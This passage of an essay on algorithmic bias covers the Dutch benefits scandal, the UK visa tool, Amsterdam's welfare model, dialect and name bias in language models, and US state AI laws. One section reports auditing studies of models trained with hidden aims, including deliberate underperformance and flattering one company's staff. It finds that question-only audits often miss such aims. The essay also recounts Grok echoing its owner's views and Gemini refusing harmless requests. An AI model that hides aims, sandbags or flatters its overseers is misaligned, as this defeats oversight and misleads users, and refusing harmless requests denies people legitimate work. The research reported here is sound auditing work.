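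The recovery rules came partly from the law and partly from how the office chose to apply it. A government advisory committee concluded that the office had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them. The severity was therefore deliberate, even if nobody had meant to target poor families.

Van Huffelen gave two reasons for the citizenship input: the Bulgarian fraud, and the experience of benefits staff that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. The fraud is a weak reason, because the input covered Germans and Ghanaians as well as Bulgarians, and the people behind the fraud were using other people's names. The staff may well have been right about the mistakes, but that seems a better reason to improve the forms than to score applicants on citizenship. The office later added more help to its website, including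 in other languages. Over the same years the input lost its predictive value, so the office dropped it from the childcare model.

In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the input. After the office explained its reasons, he replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in operation. The office therefore knew of the danger in the model's first year but kept the input for about five more years.

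The data protection authority ruled that the input discriminated by nationality, and it did not need proof of a hostile motive to reach that finding. The office could have used a less intrusive input based on the actual conditions for the benefit, such as whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully. The authority did not find racial discrimination, because it could not establish that officials had intended to distinguish by race or ethnicity or could have foreseen doing so. Amnesty International disagreed and called the model racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to reconcile with the scorecard.

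Amnesty International's case is more persuasive about what officials did outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Since people from the Dutch Caribbean are generally Dutch citizens, the citizenship input would not have raised their scores. An auditor who examined only the model would have missed this prejudice.

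It is harder to say that anyone planned the model's weights. In late 2019 the office described the 1,000 highest-scoring applications. People without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000 were over-represented. Van Huffelen attributed this partly to low-income families receiving the largest benefits, but she accepted that bias could not be ruled out. She also admitted that the office had evaluated how the model worked technically and how much money it brought in, without thinking enough about its purpose or its overall results.

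The employees who checked the applications saw neither the score nor the reasons for a selection, so they couldn't tell a parent what had looked suspicious or notice that citizenship had contributed to so many of the selections. Hiding the score could be a sensible precaution, because it keeps reviewers from being swayed by a high one, but these employees still knew that the system had selected the case.

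An auditor looking for "systematic" bias would have found the citizenship input and the people who chose it, and might have recommended deleting it. The office did delete it in October 2018, but kept using the model for another year under the same recovery rules. An auditor looking for "systemic" bias would have found those rules and the pressure to recover money, but might have overlooked the citizenship input, which the office could have removed in 2013 without waiting for parliament to change the law.

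### Acknowledgement and compensation

In May 2022 the Dutch government acknowledged past institutional racism at the tax authority. It was referring to a separate register of suspected fraudsters, called the FSV, so this was not an official finding about the risk model. Van Huffelen had already written in 2021 that "institutional bias" and the harshness of the benefits system had both harmed the families.

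The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 officials had completed nearly all the full assessments, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. Most choose a foundation called SGH to assess those losses. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

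The number of victims is also in dispute. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that 42,000 parents had come forward. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the mistakes delayed help for people the tax authority really had wronged. The ministry is not asking the wrongly recognised parents to repay their compensation.

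### The British visa tool

In the Dutch model, officials chose citizenship as an input and training determined its weight. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, reportedly gave officials more direct control. From 2015, according to the immigration law service EIN, it used a "streaming tool" to rate the risk of each visa application as green, amber or red. Campaigners said the department kept a secret list of suspect nationalities whose applicants were likely to be rated red.

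The department reportedly used refusal rates to help decide which nationalities to list. If officials examined red applications more sceptically and refused more of them, the extra refusals would help keep those applicants' nationalities on the list. Unlike the Dutch reviewers, British officials could see the rating. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the claimants' barristers, argues that this encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

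The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using it, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. The department promised a redesign that would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality". Until the redesign was complete, the department would sort most applications by facts about the individual, such as previous travel, according to HuffPost UK.

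The Home Office rejected the accusation of racial discrimination and told the BBC that it had already been reviewing the tool and wanted to make its processes "even more streamlined and secure". It could also have reasonably argued that immigration rules have to distinguish between nationalities, since only some countries' citizens need a visa. But that doesn't justify treating refusals as a measure of risk, because the department's own officials decide whom to refuse.

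In a statement published in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, Chai Patel of JCWI said that the tool "took decades of institutionally racist practices" and turned them into software. If he is right, the list was both planned and a product of institutional habit.

There is much less evidence than in the Dutch case. The lawsuit forced the department to respond, but the department withdrew the tool before a judge could rule on it. Measuring how much the tool changed applicants' chances would require the list, the refusal rates by nationality and colour, and an independent measure of which applicants broke the rules.

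### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew about this kind of failure and tried to avoid it. They built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate further. They wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher proportion of those selected, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. In 2025 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an examination of the project.

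Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. None of its 15 inputs was sex, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some could act as proxies for these. The model sent applications that scored above 0.56 to investigators rather than rejecting them. The investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

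The label recorded whether a past application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training records had this label, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model come to roughly this for every 1,000 people in each group:

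| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |
| Chance of a wrong flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the one in the third row, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The same conflict between definitions of fairness arises with bail scores.

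The city chose the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials said that unjustified investigations harm people and that they wanted to spread this burden evenly. They thought the third row focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

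Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, but differently. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model had learned from past investigations, but its bias by nationality was the opposite of theirs, so an auditor could not have predicted it by studying the caseworkers.

### The correction and the pilot

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each training record counted. Suppose that in the data, 40 of 100 people with a Western nationality are investigation-worthy, as are 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality. The training program can count each investigation-worthy record 1.25 times if the person's nationality is Western and 0.83 times if it is non-Western, and swap these weights for the other records. Half of each group is then investigation-worthy in the weighted data, so proxies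 for nationality are less useful for predicting who is investigation-worthy.

The popular definition of systematic bias is a "concerted effort to favor certain outcomes". Taken literally, that definition fits this correction better than it fits anything else in the project.

On the test data, the correction made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who received wrong flags almost equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, widened. In its entry in the Algoritmeregister, the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the city listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

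From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In most cases the bias was the reverse of what the original model had shown in the first test.

Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, since the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy. Raising it would have reduced wrong flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why they shifted from one group to another. The applicants may have changed since the earlier test, and chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city also couldn't compare the model's decisions with caseworkers' decisions from the same months, because the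 model had completely replaced their screening.

The model also failed at its main task. The city carried out more investigations than before, and they were hardly any more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure had been growing and that a council of welfare recipients the city consulted had sharply criticised the plan.

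Good intentions and a technical audit were therefore not enough to make the model fair. The audit before the pilot found a real bias, and the correction removed it from the data the city had, but the city could not tell from either what would happen with new applicants. It learned this from the pilot, which subjected some of those applicants to unnecessary investigations. Intentions still mattered in that Amsterdam had decided in advance what counted as unfair, measured it and stopped after three months, while the tax authority used its model for more than six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test its welfare model for bias, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

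Journalists could check Amsterdam's account because the city was unusually open. When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied immediately. Privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in those totals. They found no sign that the city had altered the numbers, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

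The code contained no input for nationality or sex, so reviewing it alone would have been reassuring. The journalists could trace the reversal only because the city had recorded whether each flag was justified and could break those results down by group.

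## Language models: instructed slant and learned prejudice

Amsterdam's fraud model had 15 inputs, which the city could list. A chatbot built on a language model takes any text as input, and an auditor can't expect to find one weight among its billions that represents race or politics. But companies also steer chatbots with instructions in ordinary English, which an auditor can read as easily as an age limit in hiring software. The same chatbot can therefore have both a slant that an employee wrote into its instructions and a prejudice that it learned from decades of other people's writing.

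### Four places where bias can enter

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Millions of people wrote the text, but the developers decide which of it to use, partly with automated filters that discard pages that look offensive or badly written. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Deas and colleagues, who found that these filters disproportionately remove African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. It makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The people who wrote a filter to remove abuse may not have considered dialect.

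Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it on a smaller set of example conversations. Staff, contractors or other language models write the examples, following the developer's guidelines for a good answer.

Raters then compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. The developer chooses the raters and writes their guidelines, but each rater makes judgements that the developer may never look at. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences when the text was in African American English, and often scored the dialect lower than mainstream English.

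The fourth place is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's software puts before every conversation. The developer can write one, and a company that rents the model can add its own. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that most of these parties see only their own instructions, and that users see none. An airline could have a biased booking assistant and be unable to read all the instructions the assistant follows.

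An instruction can also cause bias by accident. A company may add a line about its customers to the system prompt only to get a friendlier tone, but the line could also change the model's decisions. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message, and then gave them tasks such as ranking people in need. In one test, the user was described as Black and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to rank four candidates for an organ transplant. It ranked them A, B, C, D when the description was in the user's message. When the description was in the system prompt, it put C ahead of B and wrote its explanation in an imitation of African American English.

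### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers people who tag it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. In an explanation quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that day, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's policies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's process for reviewing such changes.

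If this account is right, somebody planned the slant, but it was hardly a "concerted effort", since it broke the company's rules. The weak review process was an institutional fault, and xAI had already had a warning in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation and the company blamed another unauthorised change.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok had also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust that month, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

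Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, readers could see over the 4 July weekend that the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction was an obvious possible cause, but xAI blamed a software update made late on 7 July. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said that an outdated instruction had been accidentally added to the prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, however extreme. An auditor who read only the published prompt could have missed this, because a published prompt shows what a company intends to send the model, which may differ from what its software sends.

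xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The company maintained that the underlying model was not at fault. Musk seemed less sure. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

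Both explanations could be true. An instruction to match the tone of other posts produces Nazi references only if the posts contain something like them and the model will imitate it. But the two explanations require different repairs. Deleting a sentence from a prompt takes a minute, while changing what a model learned from the web means filtering the text again and retraining.

A few days later xAI described a stranger problem, which Willison (2025) quotes. When someone asked the new Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI mentioned no instruction to do this. An auditor who noticed that Grok's opinions matched its owner's would reasonably have suspected that the company's leaders had ordered it, but according to xAI's account that would have been wrong. xAI fixed the problem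 by changing the prompt, so a slant that an instruction can fix was not necessarily caused by one.

### A correction at Google and a silence at America.gov

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began creating images of people. Users soon found that it would draw Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google paused the feature, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

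Google wanted a request such as "football players" to produce a range of people, since Gemini's users come from all over the world. But the model's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", Raghavan wrote. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He didn't specify whether "tuning" meant further training, a written instruction or both. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias", according to a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024).

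The images of soldiers were an unintended result of Google's plan to widen representation. Leaving the image generator alone would also have been a choice, and it would then have reproduced whatever mix of people its training pictures contained.

A more recent case is harder to explain. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information. At first, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. On 1 October, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped answering certain political questions, including ones about past elections, although it still debunked other claims by Trump. The change prompted speculation that the administration had interfered.

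The speed of the change suggests a new instruction or filter, because retraining a model usually takes longer than two days. But it doesn't show who ordered the change or why. An official might have wanted to protect the president, or a cautious contractor might have decided that a government information service shouldn't discuss elections and blocked only that subject. The log of changes to the prompt and filters, and the messages around them, would probably show who ordered it and why. Regulators are also interested in slanted answers. *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement in July 2026.

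### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can show prejudice without being told to, as ChatGPT did in its first reference letters for men and women. The best-known study of learned prejudice is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues.

They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in different dialects and judge the speakers. In place of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. They never mentioned race. For each adjective, the comparison works like this:

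association with the dialect = average of log [P(adjective | dialect version) ÷ P(adjective | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive. If the dialect makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real speakers' posts differ in subject as well as grammar.

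The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4, the newest. The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. They also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively.

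These percentages don't predict real verdicts, since no court decides cases on the basis of a tweet, but they do show that the dialect alone changed the models' decisions. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models with misspelled text and with other dialects, such as Appalachian English. They concluded that neither a bias against errors nor a bias against dialects in general adequately explained the results.

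Training on human ratings hid the models' prejudice but barely reduced it. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' answers to direct questions about African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0, while that of their associations with the dialect rose only from −1.1 to −1.0. A developer who checked only the direct questions would have concluded that the training had worked.

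All those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short texts written in both dialects. Every model judged the writer less hireable when the text was in African American English, and the share of "yes" answers fell by about 30 percentage points on average. An employer who needs standard English for writing to customers could justify a test of business writing, but not a lower rating of the applicant's intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models also gave.

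The amount of bias a test finds also depends on its format. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was generally worse when a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when it rated each alone, although some of Meta's Llama models didn't show this pattern consistently. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank a pile of applications is using something closer to the side-by-side format.

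### Names on job applications

Paired tests with names give much less consistent results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants for real entry-level job adverts. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

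Only pairs with different answers affect the result. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, larger than the 1.6-point gap Kline, Rose and Walters found among real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points.

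Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training after 2023 reversed the bias and that better methods later brought it closer to zero. This is plausible, but their "before" group is a single model, and they had no training records to check.

The averages also come from a very simple task. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic detail can bring back a bias that had seemed to disappear. With bare instructions and a warning against discrimination, the four open models they tested had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. They then kept the warning and added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. One model's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black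 applicants and women.

The researchers tested whether phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the gap, but it stayed about the same when they deleted the phrases. Asking models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one setting, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

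Hiding names doesn't fully solve the problem, since models also favoured applicants who listed a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity as it read an application:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the list of numbers the model has computed at some point in the text, u is the direction that distinguishes Black from white applicants in separate training examples, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black applicants average 3 along that direction and white applicants average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2. It cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also reduced the gap between colleges, which is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to a college's prestige. An employer can't make this edit to a model it rents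 over the internet, because the employer has no access to v.

Other tests have found bias in other directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of software that finds CVs by how closely their text matches a job advert. The software favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Because it measures similarity and doesn't answer questions about people, training a chatbot to give fair answers might not affect it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models all favoured women on Japanese-style CVs, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

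The names used in an audit also have to suit the country. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested caste as well as gender. When the researchers asked models to invent names for people in various occupations, the models chose surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other surnames. An audit using only American lists of Black and white names would not detect this.

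### When developers choose what a model learns

Törnberg's study tested names as well as dialect, and the results differed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers focused their corrections on what auditors test. It is easy to swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a CV and publish the result, but fewer people think to test dialect.

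If so, the pro-Black gap in hiring is partly deliberate. Someone decided to train against a known prejudice, and presumably wanted no gap rather than a 3-point gap the other way. The remaining prejudice against the dialect also results partly from choices. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filtered out open racism and rewarded polite answers about race, while common sets of training examples contained nothing to teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. That omission was probably an oversight in 2019, but it has been harder to call it one since *Nature* published their results in August 2024.

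A developer's attempt to correct the dialect bias may only partly work. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on some traits when the models were given one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when they were given two together.

A single model can have a prejudice learned from the web, an overcorrection by its developer, and a gap where the developer never looked. "Learned" fairly describes how all three got into the weights, but it doesn't distinguish deliberate choices from oversights.

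### Searching a model for a planted aim

Someone could also deliberately train a slant into a model, and reading the model's instructions would not reveal it. To test whether auditors can find such a slant, researchers have planted an aim in a model and asked people who didn't know what it was to look for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in 2025 in which four teams looked for a language model's hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. In another exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, sending prompts and reading the answers was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

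Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the auditor. They prepared 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

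| Access beyond ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from a standard automated test | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

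The three most successful methods used a second model to write many different prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same kinds of access helped no more than ordinary conversation. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best of the other methods overall. The honesty adjustment did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those faults. With the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 points.

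One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it through conversation. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. A paired test would have detected this favouritism immediately, but only if the auditor already knew which two groups to compare.

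These agents could take it as given that there was something to find, which an auditor of a commercial chatbot can't. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that an agent may find bad behaviour that the original model already had. The researchers could check an agent's guess against their list of planted behaviours, but an outside auditor has no such list and would still need the developer's training records to establish that anyone intended the behaviour.

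### Telling an instruction from a habit

Suppose a chatbot describes one party's candidates more warmly than another's. An employee may have put that preference in the prompt, the raters may have held it, or it may have been common in the pretraining text. The chatbot's answers could be identical in all three cases. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Those refusals could come from a company's rule about sensitive topics or from censored training text.

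Outsiders can get some clues from when a slant appears and which chatbots show it. A slant that appears overnight, like Grok's in May 2025, points to a changed instruction, a software update or a replacement model. If several companies rent the same model and only one company's chatbot is slanted, that company's prompt is the most likely cause. If all the chatbots are slanted, the cause is probably in the shared model or its training.

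An auditor with access to the prompt can learn more by asking the same questions with and without it. The auditor should test the prompt as the software sends it, including anything the software adds about the user. If removing one sentence removes the slant, the slant depended on that sentence, although its content may have come from the model's training. The auditor can then check the log of changes to find out who added the sentence and when.

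If the slant remains without the prompt, paired tests can show which signals trigger it. The tests need to cover dialect as well as names, and use the employer's real instructions and format, including ranking if the employer uses the model to rank applicants. A user's earlier conversations with the model may also affect its answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's CITP, describes a study in which 160 people asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. A test from a fresh account would have missed any effect of that memory.

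To explain a learned prejudice, the auditor needs to know what the filters removed, who rated the answers and under what guidelines, and which groups the developer tested before release. An employer that rents a model usually has none of this information, so it can measure the prejudice in its own hiring but has to ask the developer where it came from.

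## Laws that ask about intent and laws that ask about effect

An employer that rents a language model has to pay for any test of its own hiring and may not like the results. Its reasons for testing anyway depend partly on the law. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, the employer mainly needs to show what its staff intended, but if the law also covers effects, it needs to know how its decisions affect different groups. Texas has passed an AI law that covers only intentional discrimination. In 2024, Colorado passed one that also covered effects, but replaced it two years later, before it came into force.

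### Texas bans AI that someone meant to discriminate

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Protected classes include race, sex, age, religion and disability. Under the Act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate".

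Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, read this as eliminating disparate impact as a theory of discrimination under the act. That is right about liability, but the words "by itself" still allow some use of statistics as evidence. In the 1977 trucking case, the government supported its hiring figures with witnesses. The Texas attorney general could similarly present a hiring gap and a manager's email and argue that together they prove intent.

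The act doesn't define intent. In American constitutional law, knowing about an effect is not enough to prove intent. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a preference for military veterans in state jobs, at a time when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators almost certainly knew how the preference would affect women. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld it, because nobody had proved that they adopted it "because of" that effect and not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts use the same test, iTutorGroup's alleged age limits would easily meet it, but a company that discovers a skew in its advert delivery and leaves it alone would probably not have broken the act.

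Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. After a complaint through the official website, the attorney general can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring, most of which need only be "high-level", and any other documents the investigation reasonably needs. None of this requires a company to compare results by race or sex, or to write down why it chose a label. For the care-management software, the descriptions might usefully reveal that it predicted cost, but they wouldn't reveal the racial gap unless somebody had already checked for one.

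The complaints system is for consumers, and the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to start an investigation, although the ban covers hiring software. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out that Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination.

A company has 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies it. If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it doesn't. A company can avoid liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing. This sensibly rewards a company for finding an age limit that an employee added without permission. But testing is a poor way to learn what the company's leaders intended, and the act gives them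 no particular reason to look for gaps that nobody planned. A cautious lawyer might even advise against looking, because if the company measures a gap and keeps the system, somebody may later offer the record as evidence of intent.

### Colorado's duty of care, and what replaced it

Colorado's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", according to its official summary. The statute defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so it covered unintended effects.

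The law would have presumed that a company had been careful if it took certain steps. A bank using a lending model, for instance, would have had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment, and check every year that the model wasn't discriminating. If it found that the model had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The bank probably couldn't have done the annual check without comparing outcomes across groups. It would also have had a legal reason to choose those outcomes carefully, since a foreseeable risk might lie in the label the model was trained to predict.

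xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted discrimination designed to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

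The government argues in its complaint, quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, that such a law "compels discrimination" because developers would have to distort their models' outputs by race or sex to remove a disparity. The objection is serious for a correction like the one for New York's bail scores, which requires each defendant's race, but much weaker for the care-management software's new label, which helped Black patients without treating anyone according to race. The diversity exemption was easier to attack because it made a system's lawfulness depend on its aim, in a law otherwise about effects.

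No judge ruled on these arguments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the act on 14 May. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deals mostly with notices and records. It imposes no general duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and requires no impact assessments or annual reviews. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

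The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. Developers must tell their customers a system's purpose, the categories of data they trained it on and its known limitations. A company that uses the system must tell people that it does. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the part the system played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a review by a human with the power to change the decision.

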